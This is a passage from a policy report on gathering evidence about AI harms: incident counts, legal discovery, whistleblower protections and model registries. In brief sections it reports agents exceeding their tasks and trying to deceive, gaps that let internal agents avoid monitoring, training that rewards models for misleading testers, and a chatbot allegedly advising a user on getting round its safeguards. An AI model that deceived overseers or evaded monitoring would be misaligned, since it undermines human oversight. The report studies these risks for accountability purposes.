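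The centre now runs an ongoing count, the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The earlier study had already found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the method has changed, the count must have dropped well below its March level by June and then recovered, rather than rising steadily as the headline suggests. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. An agent that misbehaves in a hospital or a bank, where staff cannot share screenshots, is much less likely to appear in the count.

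Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records about agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*, one of two other, smaller collections. An agent based on generative AI had acted in 336 of these records, and 81 of those 336 (24%) involved actual harm. They warn that this share reflects the records they collected, which include researchers' demonstrations, and not the risk of using an agent.

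METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that had done so would probably not be on the list.

### Where developers cannot see

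Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. If a company runs the model through a cloud provider, the provider still handles the data and could in principle monitor it. But if somebody runs the model on a private computer, neither the developer nor a host can see how it is used, so the developer would have no log of an attack. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this makes it a mistake to rely on developers' reports alone. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

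Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy the models. That would help with accidents at ordinary businesses, but it would not cover a criminal with a private computer. For deliberate attacks, the best evidence will therefore probably come from the victims' own monitoring, as it did at Hugging Face.

Developers can also miss what happens on their own machines. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents that could let an agent avoid detection. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Better coverage may not be enough. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

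### Private conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and most of them expect nobody else to read it. Monitoring collects everyone's conversations to find a few dangerous ones. The most useful data can also be the most intimate, as with conversations about suicide. If people believe a company or the government is reading their conversations, some may stop asking for help.

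One safeguard is to get users' consent, as researchers did for WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. But people who know that others will read their chats may write differently, and those committing fraud are unlikely to agree to share theirs. Another safeguard is to release only summaries and totals, as Clio does, but these leave out detail that an investigator needs. Stein and colleagues also recommend automating most of the analysis, letting as few employees as possible see personal data, and telling users clearly about any sharing. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes searching ordinary use for signs of scheming while protecting the privacy of both customers and developers.

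Public posts raise a smaller version of the problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and used only language models that do not keep inputs for training. They reason that users who post a transcript as a warning want others to examine it. This reasoning is fair for the person who posted it, but a screenshot of someone's inbox may also contain other people's messages.

Summaries are usually enough to follow trends, and full logs are needed only to investigate a particular incident. Developers could therefore publish the summaries and store the full logs for a limited time with restricted access. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which incident reports include redacted logs and investigators can request fuller ones. They leave open exactly who may make a request and how serious an incident must be, and they acknowledge that the law on storing and sharing such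 data is unclear. Even if access is restricted, courts can order a company to hand over conversations it had promised not to read.

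## Company documents and insiders' testimony

Chat logs are a small part of what a company may have to hand over in legal discovery. In an American lawsuit, each side can also question the other's staff under oath. But this evidence tends to come out years after the harm, and a company that expects opponents to read its documents may write fewer of them.

### How American discovery works

In a federal civil case, the duty to preserve evidence for discovery begins once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The company must then keep whatever may be relevant and suspend any automatic deletion. Judges can also order a company to keep more. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI had to do so for more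 than four months.

Each side then sends the other requests for documents. A request may cover any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defence, provided the effort is proportionate to the case. The other side has thirty days to answer, though arguments over which mailboxes to search often take much longer. In the copyright case, the publishers wanted a large sample of users' conversations. OpenAI objected that this would invade their privacy, but the court ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

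A company may withhold privileged material, meaning papers prepared for the lawsuit and confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. It has to list what it withholds so that the other side can object. Privilege covers what people told their lawyers but not the facts themselves. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer that a safety filter failed, the plaintiff cannot read the email but can ask the engineer under oath whether the filter failed.

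Before the parties exchange confidential documents, the judge usually issues a protective order that lets the plaintiff's lawyers use them in the case but not publish them. A document normally becomes public only if somebody files it with the court or shows it at trial, and its owner can still ask the judge to seal it. Only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial. When the parties settle, most of what they exchanged stays secret.

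### Why exposure can work in either direction

Casper and colleagues think that legal discovery can make developers more careful if the law also requires them to keep certain records. A developer that must record the dangers it finds knows that a court may read the record, and that a jury will judge it harshly for a known danger it didn't fix. They call this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or 7D effect. Most of their fifteen proposed objectives are duties to document something.

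Without such a duty, the same exposure encourages companies to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote 2016 advice from the legal website FindLaw about an engineer who notices a possible design flaw and emails a supervisor. FindLaw treats the email as a mistake because it "may later implicate the company" in a lawsuit.

Invented figures can illustrate both halves of the argument. Suppose a product has a hidden flaw with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and a repair would cost $4 million. If an accident happens and no document proves that the company knew of the flaw, the victims win 20% of the time and collect $50 million. With such a document, they win 80% of the time and collect $150 million, since a jury can add punitive damages to punish the company.

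| Company's choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never look for the flaw | 10% × 20% × $50 million | $1 million |
| Record the flaw and leave it | 10% × 80% × $150 million | $12 million |
| Record the flaw and repair it | Cost of repair | $4 million |

Once the flaw is documented, the company saves $8 million by repairing it. But if the company doesn't have to look for flaws, it saves $3 million by staying ignorant. A duty to document changes that choice only if a missing document would cost the company more than the repair. The duty also fails if the company can satisfy it with a superficial assessment that finds nothing. And if the repair cost more than $12 million, the company would do better to document the flaw and not repair it.

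Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described the same incentive in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who fall ill have to prove that a chemical was the cause, which they can rarely do unless somebody has studied its long-term effects. The manufacturer is in the best position to pay for that research, but the results are more likely to help its opponents in court. Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer had not done basic testing, courts should presume that its product caused the harm unless the manufacturer could prove otherwise. In the example, a presumption that raised the victims' chance of winning from 20% to 80% would bring the cost of not looking to $4 million, just enough to equal the cost of the repair.

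### Ford, tobacco and Google

Casper and colleagues cite one case, Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company, as precedent for a company losing in court because of its own internal documents. In 1972 a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could fail at about 21 miles per hour. The jury heard that improvements costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Jurors also saw a Ford report that recommended postponing extra protection for fuel tanks until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

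In February 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that result in 1981. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars four months after the verdict, although by then a federal regulator had also made an initial finding that the tanks were defective. The documents clearly helped to punish Ford, but they had not made it careful in advance, since it ran the tests and wrote the report years earlier and sold the car anyway.

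The most famous Ford document compared the cost of an $11 part with the value of the lives the part would save, at $200,000 each. Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the jury never saw this memo. Ford had written it for the regulator, using the regulator's figure for the value of a life, and it dealt with fires after rollovers in American cars generally. Many people still remember it as proof that Ford put a dollar value on its customers' lives.

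Jurors may well react the same way. For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to judge invented companies. They showed companies no leniency for having weighed costs against lives, and tended to set larger awards against those that had put a higher value on a life. A company lawyer who read this would have good reason to advise against writing such an analysis.

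The tobacco cases show how much discovery can bring out and how long it can take. Smokers began suing in 1954, and for about four decades no cigarette company paid any of them damages. In 1994 the state of Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry and obtained about 35 million pages of documents. The companies had withheld many others as privileged. The judge ordered the release of some 39,000 of these because lawyers' advice loses its protection when a client uses it to further a fraud. The 1998 settlement required the companies to open their document stores to the public, and the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps an online archive of more than 14 million documents.

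The archive also contains evidence that it is incomplete. In a handwritten note, Thomas Osdene, a research director at Philip Morris, asked for important letters to be sent to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. Nobody can tell how many papers are missing.

Google is the clearest recent example of a company avoiding a written record, though the lawsuits concerned competition rather than safety. Its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to its staff even after it was legally required to preserve evidence. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing Epic Games' lawsuit against Google, found that the company had meant to keep the messages out of the litigation. He later told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and Epic won.

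In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. He was struck by how far the company went to avoid "creating a paper trail". In training called "Communicate with Care", Google told staff to avoid terms such as "market share". Employees also copied lawyers into ordinary business emails so that the messages would look legally privileged. Mehta imposed no penalty because one would not have changed his ruling. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema criticised the same habits in another case against Google, over online advertising, and also imposed no penalty.

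These cases support the second half of the argument, that exposure discourages writing, more strongly than the first. They do not fully test the 7D effect, because none of the damaging papers described here was a safety record required by law. They do show that a documentation duty would need a real penalty for missing records, since Google's deleted chats hurt it in only one of three cases.

### What lawsuits have brought out about AI

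A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which the plaintiff usually writes before any discovery. Readers can easily mistake a complaint for evidence from inside the company. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The conversations are strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they contain nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew.

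A later complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), goes further and alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing of the GPT-4o model into one week. In support, it quotes a safety researcher's warning about OpenAI's safety culture, Altman's reply, a remark by an employee, and OpenAI's own admission that the model had become too supportive. The warning, the reply and the admission were already public. Test schedules and internal messages should confirm the allegation if it is true. The complaint is a good reason to ask for those records, but it cannot replace them as evidence.

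Even the conversations do not automatically become public. OpenAI (2025) submitted the Raine transcripts to the court under seal, and the family then chose to keep only some of them sealed. OpenAI more strongly resisted releasing the conversations of the teenager who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims, their families and the provincial government have sued the company in California. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the conversations released.

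*Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI and Altman had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy, partly because the press had already described many of the messages. OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, prevented the logs' release. Corley set the release for 8 December. At the plaintiffs' request, tactical advice on making weapons or explosives will stay sealed, as will some identifying details.

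Mother Jones had already reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The release of the logs should let other people check that story against the full conversations. To judge how OpenAI handled the account, they would also need the company's internal messages about it.

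Internal messages have also come out in other cases. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) describes documents from the publishers' litigation in which OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism. Evidence that people inside a company foresaw a harm is likely to emerge only through discovery. Here, the harm they foresaw was to newspapers' business, not to anyone's safety.

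The largest release came from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. The Los Angeles Daily Journal describes how private notes, texts, emails and Slack messages from nearly a decade became exhibits, and calls the formal corporate record "almost secondary". In a deposition, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo he had written for the board in 2023, in which he accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer told the jury that OpenAI had failed to prioritise safety. But the claims before the jury were about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the lawyers looked for papers on what the founders had intended in their early years. Those papers are much less useful for finding out how OpenAI tested a particular model.

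### Subpoenas from governments

Government agencies can investigate companies without waiting for a victim to sue. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, dates the start of the investigation to that summer.

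*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. This range fits the FTC's powers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include concealing a known weakness or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. With documents on all these topics, an official can compare what a company knew with what it told its customers.

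Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC then sent demands for testimony to Anthropic's executives on 26 October, and that people at other AI companies had also received them. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The public may learn little from this for some time, because the FTC has to keep most material from its investigations confidential. Documents usually come out only if it sues or announces a settlement.

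State officials are also collecting company documents. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors allege that ChatGPT advised the suspect on weapons, timing and location, which OpenAI denies responsibility for. They have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and staff training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a group of state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI over possible harm to users. In October, eight states, including Iowa and Arizona, sued the company over ChatGPT's safety. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no system is perfect and that it has protections for teenagers.

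In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), the law professor Diego Zambrano argues that private lawsuits can serve much the same purpose as these subpoenas. Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce many of its laws, and their requests for documents bring out information that an agency would otherwise have to demand. He thinks the prospect of such requests also changes how whole industries behave, which is close to the 7D effect. The comparison fails for near misses, because a private plaintiff generally needs an injury. The FTC can ask Anthropic about the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, even though nobody could easily have sued over it.

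### Europe's penalty for withheld evidence

Courts in most of Europe have never allowed discovery on the American scale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people injured by a product a narrower form of it. The directive covers software, including AI systems. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the previous rules, from 1985.

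Suppose a family in Lyon claims that a chatbot made their son's depression worse. They must first present enough facts and evidence, such as the conversations and a doctor's report, to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

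The family must still show that the defect caused a harm the directive covers, such as medically recognised psychological damage. The court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the family shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

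This is close to Wagner's proposal but leaves an important gap. The directive's duty to disclose covers only evidence the developer has, so a developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose. Other laws could close the gap by requiring developers to run the tests. A developer that skipped one might then face the presumption for breaking a safety rule, if the courts agree that a duty to test is a safety rule.

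### When a candid report becomes evidence

As Hoefer notes, the US agencies' voluntary guidance on incidents calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports. An engineer who writes "we saw this in May and did not stop the tests" in such a report helps the next team avoid the mistake, but also creates evidence for a legal complaint against the company.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, and found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation after a data breach so that its results will be privileged. Some tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, some restrict who in the company may see the findings, and some ask for no written report at all. These practices give companies better protection in court, but the companies learn less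 about how to prevent the next breach. AI companies could respond to incidents in the same way.

After the Hugging Face attack, CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, which is the usual arrangement for claiming legal privilege, though OpenAI also published its own long report. Courts may reject a privilege claim even when a company uses this arrangement. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if nobody had sued.

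In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. Without this rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault. The plaintiff can still cite the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies that. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule does not cover investigations after an accident, so a company that records why it made a repair may still create evidence against itself.

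State rules can be harsher on companies. The California Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove negligence. The Raine case is in a California state court and includes strict liability claims. The figures OpenAI published on how often its default model responded badly in suicide-related conversations could therefore be useful to the family's lawyers as well as to researchers. That possibility might make a company reluctant to publish such figures again.

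Lawmakers could extend to incident reports the protection that repairs already have. A related idea is a safe harbour for companies that report in good faith. Victims would lose some evidence, but if the protection covered only the report, they could still obtain the logs and question the engineers. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, protects reports in a different way, by exempting developers' incident reports from the state's public records law. This keeps a journalist from obtaining a report through a records request to the state, but does not in itself stop a plaintiff from requesting the company's own copy.

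Casper and colleagues propose that courts compare different developers' documents. They offer this as a way to raise standards, but it might also reduce the conflict. If five developers have all recorded that users can persuade their models to ignore a safeguard, the record no longer looks like an admission of wrongdoing by any one of them. A developer whose files never mention the problem would have to explain the omission.

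American judges can already consider what is customary in an industry, but *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows the limit of such evidence. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, if every AI developer tests badly, comparing their documents will not reveal it. The comparison has to consider quality rather than the number of hazards listed, because a developer that lists forty may have looked harder than one that lists five. Rivals will also object to showing their security measures to each other's lawyers.

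### Insiders

Employees can sometimes speak long before discovery begins, and they can tell investigators which documents to ask for. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash testing, testified in the Grimshaw case that top managers had approved the Pinto knowing that its tank was vulnerable. In the late 1980s and early 1990s Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of documents, including a 1963 memo in which the cigarette maker's general counsel called nicotine "an addictive drug". The papers reached the press in May 1994, four years before Minnesota's lawsuit was settled. A few weeks earlier, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

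An insider sees only part of a company and may have a grievance against it. The documents Williams copied were so damaging because readers did not have to take his word for what they said. A company can much more easily dismiss testimony that rests only on an employee's memory, but an employee who takes documents may be breaking a contract or the law.

AI companies have been able to put strong pressure on employees to keep quiet. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate committee that departing staff would lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. They also had to keep the agreement secret. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024 after the press reported on them.

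SB 53 gave AI employees in California new protection in September 2025, but it covered fewer people than early drafts had. According to the San Francisco Public Press, those drafts covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. After amendments made between 2 and 5 September, only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" had the special protection for reporting dangers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that companies had worried about trade secrets and unfair publicity. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

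The newspaper's comparison with other industries is unflattering. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. Its table also lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, which goes too far. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law works in two tiers:

- Any employee may report what he or she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law. This includes a developer's failure to report a serious incident, or a false statement by a large developer about how it manages catastrophic risks.
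- Employees in safety roles may also report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken a law or suffered harm. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

Someone who feared a model might kill 40 people would thus have no clear protection under the second tier, and few people could estimate the death toll of a novel failure that precisely. Contractors have no protection under either tier, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangers. The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million. The institute thinks an employee's own lawsuit for damages could deter retaliation more, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*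 describes the available remedies as so unclear that any such case would be long and expensive.

The law's most useful feature may be its requirement for internal reporting. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for safety concerns, give monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and report to the board every quarter. These updates also leave a record, so a court could ask for the board's copies if the company later claimed that nobody had warned it.

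A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such cases. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

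The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

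Both accounts could be partly true. An employee could have shared something outside OpenAI's agreed terms with METR while honestly trying to help. A company could also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who had embarrassed it. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge between them, but OpenAI has published neither the messages nor the findings of its investigation.

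SB 53 might not have helped the three even if California law governed their contracts. They probably count as safety employees, but the law protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to METR. The institute also notes that outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation if they report a danger themselves. If one of the researchers sued over the dismissal, the messages could come out in discovery, though OpenAI might claim privilege over the investigation if its lawyers ran it.

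## Registries of AI models

Anyone demanding a company's documents must first know which company to ask. Most businesses are easy to find because the law requires them to register and name an agent to accept legal papers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar national registry of the most capable AI models, listing the developer responsible for each. Officials could use it to match an incident to a model and to see which developers had reported no incidents. An incident database can't identify those developers because it only lists developers with recorded incidents.

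### What developers would file

The proposal mostly asks for facts that a developer already has.

| Subject | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact |
| Versions | The name of each version, its release date, and whether it is still on the market |
| Openness | The licence, and whether the public can get the weights, training data or code |
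| Size | The number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), in total and in use at one time |
| Computing power | The operations used in all stages of training, to within 10% |
| Training data | The number of tokens, to within 5%, and types such as text or genetic data, but not the sources |
| Architecture | The general design, without enough detail to copy it |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider, but not the location of data centres |
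| Security | How the company protects the weights, data and code |
| Tests | The methods and results of any evaluations it has run, though it need not run any |
| Purpose | A few plain sentences, plus any other major uses it has found |
| Monitoring | What it watches for after release, and when it would alert the authorities |

A developer would file an entry before giving the public access to a model, and would confirm or correct it twice a year. To limit the work, the developer could group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it clearly exceeded the rest of the family, for example by 20% in size or computing power. For any other version, the developer would only have to give its name.

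McKernon and colleagues would let only approved officials read the entries, because they fear that rivals would copy designs and that criminals would learn from the test results. Everyone else could check only whether a developer had registered a particular model. Enforcement would rely mainly on customers. A business that used a qualifying model without checking that it was registered could be fined. Developers that failed to register could also be fined a share of their turnover.

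The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose leaves out models that are never released to the public, although they accept that a model can do harm during testing. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the registry would not have listed it. The duty that Casper and colleagues propose would cover unreleased models too. Developers would have to file more, and early entries would be less accurate, but after the events of 2026 this broader duty looks like the better rule.

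The required fields also omit how much people use a model. The closest field is annual revenue, which is suggested but not required. Officials would have a list of models to ask about, but not the usage totals they need to turn incident counts into rates. Developers could add usage figures to the half-yearly update with fairly little work, since they already measure use to bill for it.

### China, Europe and New York

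In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found model registration in China, the EU and South Korea, but not in the other four jurisdictions they compared. The United States had come close with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to notify the government of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. No model had passed that threshold by September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

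China's registry began with recommendation algorithms. Its 2021 rules cover algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". A provider has ten days from launch to file its name, the field of use and a self-assessment with the internet regulator, which publishes only a short description. Later rules extended the system to generative AI. A company must now pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, so the filing works more like a licence. The regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. These counts include only services offered to the public, so a model that a laboratory uses only internally does not need to be registered, even if it is dangerous.

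Whether a system belongs in the EU's database depends instead on its use. Companies will have to register systems meant for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or education, before they sell them, and public authorities will have to register their use of such systems. Under the AI Act's 2024 text, an entry gives contact details, the system's purpose, the kind of data it uses and a short account of how it works, so McKernon and colleagues slightly understate the database's value when they describe it as mainly a contact directory. Most entries will be public, but those on policing and migration will go into a restricted section. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, moving the date for the uses the database covers from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

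New York's registry will start first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and "large frontier developers" must register by then. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the law firm Davis Polk. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, opened the registration portal on 10 November. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the new office's first full-time appointment only seven weeks earlier.

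The statute, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a developer to give its names and addresses, its owners and three contacts on the form. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one lists only holders of at least 50%, so a developer that goes public will usually have much less to disclose. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or the model changes owner. The state will publish the list of developers without their contacts.

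The statute does not list individual models among the required contents of a statement, so New York will have a registry of developers. An official could use it to find a contact at OpenAI, but not to find out how many models the company runs. However, a statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could probably ask for model names and usage figures without new legislation.

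| | Trigger | Main contents | Public access | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (generative AI) | Public service that could sway opinion | Provider, use, self-assessment, security assessment | Names and short descriptions | 346 services (March 2025) |
| EU database | Sensitive use, such as hiring | Provider, purpose, data, how the system works | Most entries | None due before December 2027 |
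| New York | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Company, owners, contacts | List of developers | Not known; due by 1 January 2027 |

New York's penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. But the law also bars unregistered developers from developing, deploying or operating frontier models in the state, which should matter far more to a company with customers there.

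### Do companies and agencies comply?

Evidence from an older disclosure scheme, New York City's Local Law 144, is discouraging. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these documents, searching as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

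About 5% of the 391 employers published an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of them had to. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. The compliance rate would be about 18% if the law covered a quarter of the employers, and nearly 100% if it covered only one in twenty. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean that an employer broke the law or that the law did not apply to it.

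The city has not cleared this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

Hadley (2022) compared nine policies in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* and gave low priority to databases of AI technologies or incidents. She expected more from audits before release, and cited New York City's law as an example. That law's record suggests that audits need a registry, since an inspector without a list of the tools in use cannot tell which audits are missing. The EU's 2024 AI Act has a sensible remedy. A company that judges its system exempt, even though the system is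 used in one of the sensitive fields, must still register it and summarise its reasons so that an official can check the judgement.

The other scheme covers the British government's own tools. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. Government policy has required central departments to do this since February 2024, but there is no fine for failing to publish. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that the site held nine records and that no department had added one since the requirement began. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, and departments have published more since.

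A National Audit Office survey in late 2023 had already found that 32 of 87 government bodies were using AI. Not all of those tools needed a record, so here too the compliance rate can't be calculated from the number of records. Still, the number of records more than tripled within about two months of the Guardian's story, after departments had published none for nine months. Publicity may have prompted departments to publish when the rule alone had not, which is an argument against keeping a registry entirely confidential.

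### Computing power and revenue as triggers

A registry for every AI model would be unmanageable, so each scheme needs a cut-off. Computing power is popular because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of New York's threshold, although the model rivalled leading American models at the time.

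Critics such as Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argue that computing power is a poor and unstable measure of risk. The DeepSeek case supports them, and the problem gets worse over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every nine months, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in September 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. The largest new models may still exceed a fixed threshold, but models that match the abilities of earlier large models with less computing power will fall below it.

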